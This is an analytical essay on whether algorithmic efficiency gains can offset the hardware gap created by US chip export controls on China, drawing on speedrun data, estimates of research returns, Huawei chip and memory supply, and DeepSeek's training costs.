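Progress can become too slow to matter long before it reaches a limit, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The returns parameter, *r*, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. In the definition Epoch AI uses, doubling the total research effort spent on a problem so far multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. Efficiency doubles if *r* is 1, quadruples if *r* is 2, and grows by only about 40% if *r* is 0.5.

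Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put *r* at about 1. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the log growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. They assume that efficiency triples each year, as the 2024 scaling-law paper found, and that effort does too, because developers have roughly tripled both their staff and their chips each year. The ratio is then log 3/log 3, or 1.

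By this estimate, efficiency tripled every year only because research effort did too. If effort stayed at its current level, the yearly gain would fall from 3x to 2.1x in the first year, 1.5x in the second and 1.3x in the third. After ten years, the total gain would be about 12x, compared with 59,000x if effort kept tripling. Developers can't triple their staff every year for long, so the gains will slow unless something else provides the extra effort.

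AI systems might provide it. Suppose they do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research they do in a given time. Each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

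| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total for a 32x gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |

If *r* is below 1, progress fades even though AI does the research. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, and at *r* = 2 the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so progress would quickly reach whatever limit exists.

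Published estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, as Epoch AI's essay shows. Most assume that efficiency has been growing threefold a year. With Anson Ho's preferred figure of tenfold, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would give an *r* of log 10/log 3, or 2.1. But Ho points out that such calculations credit research with gains that came from using old inventions, such as the Transformer, in larger training runs. Correcting for this would lower *r*, and he can't say which of the two corrections is larger.

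### What the nanoGPT speedrun shows

The nanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which METR counted a 31-fold speedup, can show whether returns diminish on a single problem with a fixed dataset and machine (eight H100 chips). The times below come from METR and from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (WR stands for world record).

| Date | Record time | Speedup since the previous row |
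|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15x |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost none |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.3x |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 1.6x |

Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months, and for half a year the contest seemed to have reached its limit. The record then fell again at about 3x a year between July 2025 and March 2026, so anyone who took the mid-2025 record as the limit would have been wrong by at least a factor of two.

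The early gains were fast because contestants could copy existing techniques. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from and found that imported techniques produced 6.7x of the total speedup, adapted ones 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x. Just one of the first 20 records relied on an invention (Muon, which large developers later adopted), compared with about a third of the later records. Contestants were at first mostly catching up with published research, so the later, slower pace is a better guide to what new ideas can add.

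Almost all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations, not from using the chips better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimated that other improvements, such as higher utilisation, contributed only about 1.1x, which leaves roughly 28x for better methods. The split is approximate because he used AI models to estimate the operations behind each record. The starting code was already well tuned, so there was little to gain from higher utilisation. For 2019 to 2024, when developers still had more tuning to do, he attributes about 2.25x to higher utilisation.

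In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of new gains from interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. Since January 2025, each 1% speedup has taken about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, and this hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Before that, when contestants could still import known techniques, a 1% speedup cost about $200. These figures are rough, because the AI model's estimates agreed poorly with what the contestants remembered. METR also doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range.

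The value of *r* is hard to estimate from these numbers. By METR's count, total spending on labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 while training time fell by 57%. Five times the effort gave 2.3 times the speed, so *r* would be about 0.5. But the count leaves out the years of research elsewhere that contestants drew on. If that work belongs in the starting total, cumulative effort grew by much less than fivefold and *r* was higher. Most estimates of *r* have this problem, because nobody knows where the relevant research began.

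Gundlach expects the speedrun to hit a limit eventually, though he thinks several more orders of magnitude of improvement are possible if contestants make larger changes to the model's design. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has acknowledged that some of the existing gains may not carry over to larger models, but Gundlach found the gains only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million.

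### Whether finding better algorithms takes more compute

Research effort includes compute as well as people, but the speedrun needed very little compute. Each of the two contestants METR interviewed had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Many improvements in large models also began with small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, which eight H100s running at 40% utilisation could now do in three and a half hours.

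However, Barnett found that the compute needed to test an algorithmic improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that needed almost none. If this continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> operations to test, or a month on 1,000 H100s.

His figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Failures could account for most of the compute, since the speedrun contestants said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller trials and stop the bad ones sooner, so past research may have used more compute than it needed.

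In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues asked whether small experiments can identify the right improvements. They divided improvements into compute-independent and compute-dependent ones (much the same as scale-independent and scale-dependent). They trained a model at two sizes and measured each method's compute-equivalent gain over a plain baseline.

| Change to the model | Their classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
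|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Sparse attention (skips some token comparisons) | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (shares cached data) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |

The 3.5x gain at the smaller size shows that researchers with very little compute can make real progress. But roughly doubling the model's size cut the gain to 1.8x, so calling the methods behind it "compute-independent" is too strong. The two compute-dependent methods wasted compute at the smaller size and nearly broke even at the larger one. A researcher who could train only the small model would have rejected both. The experiment used only two sizes and short training runs, so it can't show how either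 trend continues at larger scales.

Large developers also have the opposite problem. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute makes better algorithms harder to discover as well as to use. The Transformer fits this account, since its inventors could build it with little compute, but its full value appeared only in runs that used far more.

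There is a reply to this. Researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that researchers who faced a long-term shortage might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Nobody has tested this on a large scale, so past experience may exaggerate how much compute discovery needs. (The next section works out what this means for a country with restricted access to chips.)

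A related question is whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If research output is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or compute, and compute is the scarcer, then a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips will achieve nothing extra. If output is proportional to the square root of researchers times compute, they will achieve ten times as much. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate which case is closer to the truth from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute at leading AI companies. One version of their calculation suggested that labour and compute are good substitutes, but another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, suggested that they are not. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

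### AI systems as researchers

AI can already find improvements without human help, but the best public test suggests that it soon runs out of them. In its July study, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and access to 32 H100s for experiments, to improve on the speedrun record from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, achieved no speedup that a second check confirmed. Human improvements cost $2,500 per 1%, so people would have made more progress with the full budget. Claude Opus 4.8 was cheaper than people only up to about $3,300 of spending, and GPT-5.5 only up to about $2,300.

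The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only some of the changes, worth 50 to 60% of these gains. He described most of the models' work as fiddling with settings, though he admired GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most runs' costs. METR thinks its setup wasted money on them but doubts that a cheaper setup would raise the final speedup much. The test also didn't measure what people can do with AI assistance.

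Newer models are doing better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the contest limited to the optimizer, the rule for updating parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap the company uses to score models, Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. This task is narrower than METR's, so the results don't show that Fable 5 would beat human contestants in the main speedrun, but they do make METR's figures a poor guide to the latest models.

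Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would make software progress accelerate by itself, without more people or chips. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Three effects have to multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The returns to research are the *r* of about 1 described above. For the last term, they estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency. Progress accelerates by itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, because a gain of 4.5 points would then roughly double the research effort.

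The paper's rough estimate of the actual effect is that each point on the index raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by about 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The economists think the engineers' figure is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, and even 2x would amount to only 4% per point.

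So the condition doesn't appear to hold yet, but this conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of past progress. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho believes, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The engineers' 9% would then be enough for acceleration, while the survey's 4% would not. Scale-dependence, however, means that research contributed less to past gains, so the threshold should be higher.

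AI's effect on research is also growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both companies benefit from seeming close to automating research, but the evidence points to a rising trend. Forecasts from August 2025 were more cautious. The median expert in a METR survey gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong prediction record) gave 8%.

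Faster research may still produce only a brief burst of efficiency gains. Suppose half of a training run's compute goes to generating text for the model to learn from, and half to updating its parameters. If AI makes only text generation ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a gain of 1.8x. Further improvements to text generation can't bring the total gain above 2x, because updating the parameters still takes 50 units.

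AI is also likely to help most with work whose results it can check quickly and with little compute. Making kernels faster qualifies, because a program can time each attempt in seconds, but faster kernels can't raise utilisation above 100%. Gains from new model designs don't have that limit, but a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training to find out whether a design works.

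## Working out what efficiency gains do to a hardware gap

However long algorithms keep improving, their effect on a hardware gap depends on who gets the improvements. People arguing about export controls often overlook this and conclude that rapid software progress must be helping the country with fewer chips catch up.

### The ratio

Dividing the leader's effective compute by the follower's over the same period gives

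gap in effective compute = hardware gap × (leader's utilisation ÷ follower's utilisation) × (leader's algorithmic efficiency ÷ follower's algorithmic efficiency)

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's peak compute, and both use the same algorithms and run their chips at 30% utilisation. The gap is 10 × 1 × 1, or 10. If the follower's engineers raise utilisation to 45%, the gap falls to 10 × 30/45, or 6.7. They can't repeat this, because another gain of the same size would take them to 67.5%, higher than any developer has reported for a large training run. If the leader's engineers also raise utilisation to 45%, the gap goes back to 10.

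If both sides make their algorithms three times as efficient, a tenfold hardware gap is still tenfold, because 10 × 3/3 = 10. To cancel that gap with algorithms alone, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's and would have to stop the leader from copying them.

### The lag

A follower can stay ten times behind for ever and still reach every level that the leader reaches, only later. This matters if the worry is a particular capability, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security holes, because training such a model takes a certain amount of effective compute and no more. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level is

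lag = log(gap in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in the follower's effective compute)

With a tenfold gap, the lag depends on how fast algorithms improve and on whether the follower gets more chips.

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Lag if the follower adds no chips | Lag if the follower's compute grows 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23x | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
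| 10x | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

If the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year, the ratio stays at 10. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the follower stays about eleven months behind. If the follower adds no chips while the leader keeps growing, the follower reaches the leader's present level after 2.1 years, but by then the leader's effective compute is about 180 times the follower's.

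The lag grows if the follower adds chips more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader's compute quadruples each year and the follower's doubles, while both triple their algorithmic efficiency. The follower now needs 1.3 years to reach the leader's present level, but in two years it will need 2.1 years to reach the level the leader has then.

Secrecy also lengthens the lag. If the follower learns each new method a year after the leader, and methods improve threefold a year, the gap in effective compute is 30-fold instead of tenfold. With both sides' compute growing fourfold a year, the lag rises from 0.9 years to 1.4. The same delay widens the gap more when methods improve faster. At tenfold a year, the gap would be 100-fold. If some methods never reach the follower, the gap keeps growing. For example, if the leader's methods improve threefold a year and the follower's twofold, a tenfold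 gap becomes 34-fold in three years.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always needs ten times as many chips to match the leader when both use the same method. But if improvements are scale-dependent, the follower gains less from new methods while it waits for those chips. By Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025, algorithms improved about 3.5x a year for developers whose training runs kept growing and 1.9x a year at a fixed, very small scale. At those rates, a follower would close a tenfold gap to the leader's present level in 1.8 years with the full benefit, but in 3.6 years with only the fixed-scale benefit.

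### Wider access and better performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts with a curve that relates a developer's spending on compute to its model's performance. Cheaper chips or better algorithms shift the whole curve. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). The lag measures how quickly access spreads, and the ratio measures how much further ahead the leader can go with the same improvements.

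An invented example in Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates both effects. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points. The table extends the example to a leader with $100 million and a follower with $10 million, both of whom use every new method.

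| Tenfold efficiency gains so far | Leader's score | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| One | 80% | 60% |
| Two | 100% | 80% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

After one gain, the follower matches the leader's earlier score, but the leader is still 20 points ahead. After three, both can solve 100% of the tasks, so the leader's ten times greater compute no longer gives it better results. Pilz and his co-authors call this a performance ceiling, and give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. They say that many uses of AI have a ceiling of some kind, but they also cite a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, which suggested that most uses were still far from the technical limit on accuracy.

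Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, after the low reported training cost of DeepSeek's V3 led many people to conclude that developers would soon need fewer chips. He replied that better models are so valuable that companies spend what they save on training stronger ones. Past budgets support him. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, even though algorithms had improved. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei repeated that spending had risen faster than costs had fallen. His company competes with DeepSeek, but he denied that avoiding competition was his reason for wanting export controls. His argument holds only while stronger models remain worth their price, which is uncertain for some tasks because performance can reach a ceiling.

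This distinction also clarifies the dispute between Huang and Patel over whether compute has a threshold. Huang was talking about access when he said China already has enough compute for the capabilities Patel feared, while Patel's claim that any extra compute helps was about performance. Both claims can be true of the same country, and which matters more depends on how the model is used. A model that helps someone make a toxin becomes dangerous once it reaches a certain level of skill, however good other people's models are. In trading or computer security, much depends on having a better model than the opponent, so a small lead can matter a lot.

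### Deployment and concentration

A developer also needs compute to run its model after training it. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares AI compute to factories. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but not many units of it, and it can't try out many other products. He therefore expected Chinese developers to match American models while the United States kept a large advantage in how widely it could use AI. If AI systems do the work of remote employees, he argues, a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many.

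Shared progress doesn't change that ratio. If the leader can run a million copies of a model and the follower 100,000, a method that makes inference ten times as efficient lets them run ten million and one million. The leader can still do ten times as much work, but the follower now has the million copies that Patel worried about. Even in deployment, then, efficiency gains weaken a control meant to keep the follower below a fixed number of copies.

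National totals are also a poor measure of what the best laboratory in each country can train. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips. Suppose the leading country has 10 units of compute, split equally among five laboratories, while the follower has 1 unit and gives half of it to one laboratory. The leader's laboratories then have 2 units each and the follower's has 0.5, so the gap between laboratories is 4 rather than 10. Harithas thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and could possibly keep up as those grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected this approach to fail in the long run because he thought a single leading model might need millions of chips by 2030.

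In Heim's comparison, half of the follower's chips go to one laboratory, which leaves fewer for other companies, their experiments and ordinary users. A government can get around a control on training by concentrating chips this way, but the control then limits deployment more.

### Whether scarcity makes the follower more inventive

Some critics say that the controls backfire by forcing Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods. This is a claim about the last term of the ratio. If scarcity improves the follower's algorithms faster than abundance improves the leader's, the gap shrinks every year. One reason to take the idea seriously is Harithas's argument that today's models need so much compute partly because researchers adopted the Transformer to exploit the chips they had, and that researchers with different chips may therefore find a very different design.

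Ashley Lin and Heim reject the argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They point out that American companies also work hard to save compute, and that researchers with few chips can run fewer experiments and can't fully exploit what they find. They add that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because such start-ups usually also have less money and fewer researchers.

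The critics' argument also requires the follower's advantage to be large and lasting. If the follower's algorithms improve fourfold a year and the leader's threefold, a tenfold hardware gap takes eight years to close, even if it never widens. If the hardware gap doubles every year, the follower must improve its algorithms more than twice as fast as the leader to gain any ground. The follower must also keep its methods secret. Amodei expected American companies to soon adopt any DeepSeek innovations they had not already made privately. Secrecy probably favours the leader at present. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories tend to publish their work, while Pilz and his co-authors observe that leading Western developers have largely stopped, so their advances now spread through leaks, staff who change jobs and independent discovery.

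Another version of the critics' argument doesn't depend on scarcity. If everyone's methods keep improving, the chips China already has will eventually be enough to train any model that exists today. Lin and Heim don't deny this, and describe the controls as cumulative constraints rather than an absolute barrier. The lag table supports the critics on this point, since even at the slowest rate shown, a follower with no new chips closes a tenfold gap to a fixed level within three years.

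### Whether more old chips can make up the difference

Huang's other argument was about the hardware gap itself. He told Patel that China has so much electricity, and so many empty data centres with the power connected, that its developers could simply combine four or ten times as many 7-nanometre chips. Ten chips with a tenth of the speed do have the same total peak performance, but the approach depends on whether China can make enough of them.

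Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" in its record year, but Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has a peak 4-bit speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300.

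Researchers combine the number and speed of chips by counting H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, or 26 times as many. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips in its present mix to match Nvidia. The tenfold increase Huang mentioned would bring Huawei to only 38% of Nvidia's output.

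The gap per chip depends on the number format. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put it at only 3x between Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's B200, because they compared 16-bit speeds. They also noted that large clusters of Huawei chips had often run at poor utilisation. Huawei has reported good utilisation in its own training runs, but a customer with less help might do worse. If using a larger cluster cut utilisation from 40% to 30%, the follower would need a third more chips than the per-chip gap implies.

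Huang was probably right that China has enough capacity to make the chips' processing circuits. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's AI processors, it would be enough for tens of millions of processor dies a year, but the same factories also make Huawei's phone chips. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Such losses make each working chip more expensive, but a government willing to pay can accept them.

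Memory is the weak point in Huang's case. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI's account suggests that the plentiful supply Huang described came largely from a stockpile. Before American controls took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026.

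| Memory for Huawei's 2026 chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of other types | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These figures are all Epoch AI's estimates, and even the 240,000 is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM from a supplier it had not named.

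Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's total computing output in 2026 would be about 200 times Huawei's. Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte. By 2028, growing Chinese production could reduce the difference in memory to 11x. But Nvidia's newer chips would get nine times as much computing speed per gigabyte as Huawei's, so its total output would still be about 100 times Huawei's. More chips would therefore help Huawei less than Huang's argument implies, because Nvidia's chips keep getting faster.

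Smuggling would make little difference. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from China, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output, and the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion. Even an optimistic projection for 2030, with memory factories expanding across China, gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

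Huang's case is stronger for inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. One version of the Ascend 950 has half the B300's bandwidth at what Epoch AI guesses is half the price, so a dollar would buy about as much bandwidth from either company. Huawei also links more chips together than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips and draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware, which is reasonable where electricity is cheap. Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips, but distant chips must share links that can become congested, and the company has not published measurements of how much this slows them.

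Even people who share Huang's confidence in Chinese chips see a shortage for now. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind and that their only problem was production capacity, according to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. He expected the shortage to hold the industry back from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years. Chinese chipmakers plan to raise their monthly output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 to more than 500,000 by 2030, the site reports. If they succeed and memory production keeps pace, using more old chips could become a serious strategy in the 2030s.

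### How wide the gap is, and how fast it grows

China's own production understates the compute its developers can use, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these sources and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Roughly 0.5 million came from legal imports, another 0.5 million from smuggling and 0.9 million from Chinese manufacturers. The largest part, about 1 million, is in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. A separate estimate, based on the compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same total.

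The world total in that article is 20 million. Counting everything China doesn't use as American, which exaggerates the American share, gives a gap of 17.2/2.8, or about 6x. If China lost all its remote access and others used those chips instead, the gap would be 10x. Enforcing the November 2026 rule on remote computing could therefore change the gap as much as a large improvement in utilisation would.

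Other estimates vary mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for end of 2025 | Number of chips, ignoring their speed | 3x |
| ChinaTalk | Compute China can use and the rest of the world's | 6x |
| RAND, 2025 | Total compute in each country | 6x in its chart, "roughly 10" in its text |
| Bernstein, for 2025 | AI compute in each country | 7x |
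| Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | Operations available to each country | 10x |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | Huawei's yearly output and Nvidia's | 26x |
| Huang, 2026 | The United States and anywhere else | 100x |

聯合新聞網 reports an estimate by Bernstein, a research firm. Patel's tenfold figure is near the top of the range for existing compute. Huang's 100x figure is far outside that range and resembles only the 2028 projection for Chinese chips made with Chinese memory.

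Yearly output determines where the gap is heading. Adding Epoch AI's 2026 output figures for Huawei and Nvidia to ChinaTalk's figures for existing chip stocks gives 3.7 million H100-equivalents for China and 40 million for everyone else, so the gap grows from 6x to 11x in one year. This calculation is rough because it leaves out Google's chips, those made by Huawei's Chinese competitors, and China's purchases of foreign chips. DIGITIMES expects all Chinese vendors to ship 2.1 million advanced AI chips in 2026, about 13% of the world market by number of chips. Including Huawei's Chinese competitors would make the gap grow more slowly but probably wouldn't stop it from growing, since most of them make weaker chips.

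On these figures, China's compute grows by only about 1.3x in 2026. With algorithms improving threefold a year for everyone, China would take about 1.3 years to reach the level the leader had at the start of 2026. If neither side's growth rate changed, the lag would grow to 1.7 years by the start of 2027.

### What the controls can achieve in each case

The table starts from a tenfold hardware gap and shows the gap in effective compute three years later, with and without further widening in hardware.

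| What happens to software | If the hardware gap stays at 10x | If it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| The follower raises utilisation once, from 30% to 45% | 6.7x | 53x |
| Both sides improve algorithms 3x a year | 10x | 80x |
| The follower improves them 4x a year, the leader 3x | 4.2x | 34x |
| The leader improves them 3x a year, the follower 2x | 34x | 270x |

A one-off gain in utilisation does little to weaken controls that keep the hardware gap growing. If the gap widens by 1.8x a year, as in the rough calculation for 2026, that growth cancels an improvement from 30% to 45% in about eight months. If the controls only hold the gap steady, the same improvement permanently removes a third of their effect, unless the leader's engineers match it.

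If shared progress continues, controls can only delay a given capability, by roughly one to two years at the growth rates used here. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. In Patel's example, Anthropic could let American companies use Mythos to repair their software before China had anything similar. Pilz and his co-authors warn that some dangers may have no such repair. They doubt, for instance, that a very capable model of proteins could easily find cures for toxins that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design. A delay would only postpone harm of that kind. The controls also preserve the leader's advantage in the number of copies it can run and in the quality of its best models, for as long as better quality is still useful.

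If efficiency gains continue and one country keeps them secret, they could make chip controls either ineffective or much stronger. If the follower has the better methods, the controls lose some of their effect every year, and the leader can offset this only by widening the hardware gap faster. If the leader has them, its overall advantage grows even when both countries buy chips at the same rate, but only while the methods stay secret, and chip controls don't protect that secrecy.

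Controls might also create private progress for the leader indirectly, if finding new methods takes a lot of compute. Amodei makes this argument when he says that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help build better ones. A country with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers, so its algorithms might improve faster too. This is the most ambitious case for the controls. It depends on how much compute limits research output and how long the leader can keep the results to itself, and nobody has yet measured either well.

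## Checking the estimate against what Chinese developers have done

Chinese developers have worked under American chip controls since October 2022, so we can check the estimates above against their record. If software can only close the utilisation gap once, Chinese models should have caught up a little as engineers tuned their code, then fallen further behind each year as the hardware gap widened. If algorithms keep improving and the improvements spread, their lag in months should have held roughly steady or shrunk.

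The two views also imply very different lags. In 2026, China faces a roughly sixfold hardware gap, and its compute is growing about 1.3x a year. With those figures, a follower that made no algorithmic progress would need almost seven years to reach the leader's present level. Raising its utilisation from 40% to 55% would shorten that to 5.6 years. If its algorithms instead improved threefold a year, it would need 16 months.

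### The controls and the routes around them

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and make its own. They covered chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links to other chips. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. Performance density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3.

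Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 for China. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models in rented data centres in South-East Asia, according to ZDNet Korea, citing the Financial Times.

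Renting was possible because BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, as WilmerHale notes. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporting chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries requires a licence too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Because that guidance concerned exports, the subsidiaries could still rent other companies' chips.

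The US also reopened one route for exporting chips to China when BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review on 13 January 2026. But according to Hindustan Times, China then effectively blocked H200 imports to make its companies buy domestic chips, and a large number of H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

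The rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts how Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Almost all the evidence below therefore comes from a period when Chinese developers could legally rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy.

### What DeepSeek saved, and how

The best-known evidence for Huang's side is DeepSeek's December 2024 figure of $5.6 million for training V3. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

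The figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as the technical report states, and it isn't the purchase price of the chips. At the H100's 2023 price of about $30,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost around $61 million. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was a third to a half as many as a major American developer had.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 shows where the saving came from. Llama 3.1 came out five months earlier, and V3 matches or beats it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

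| | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
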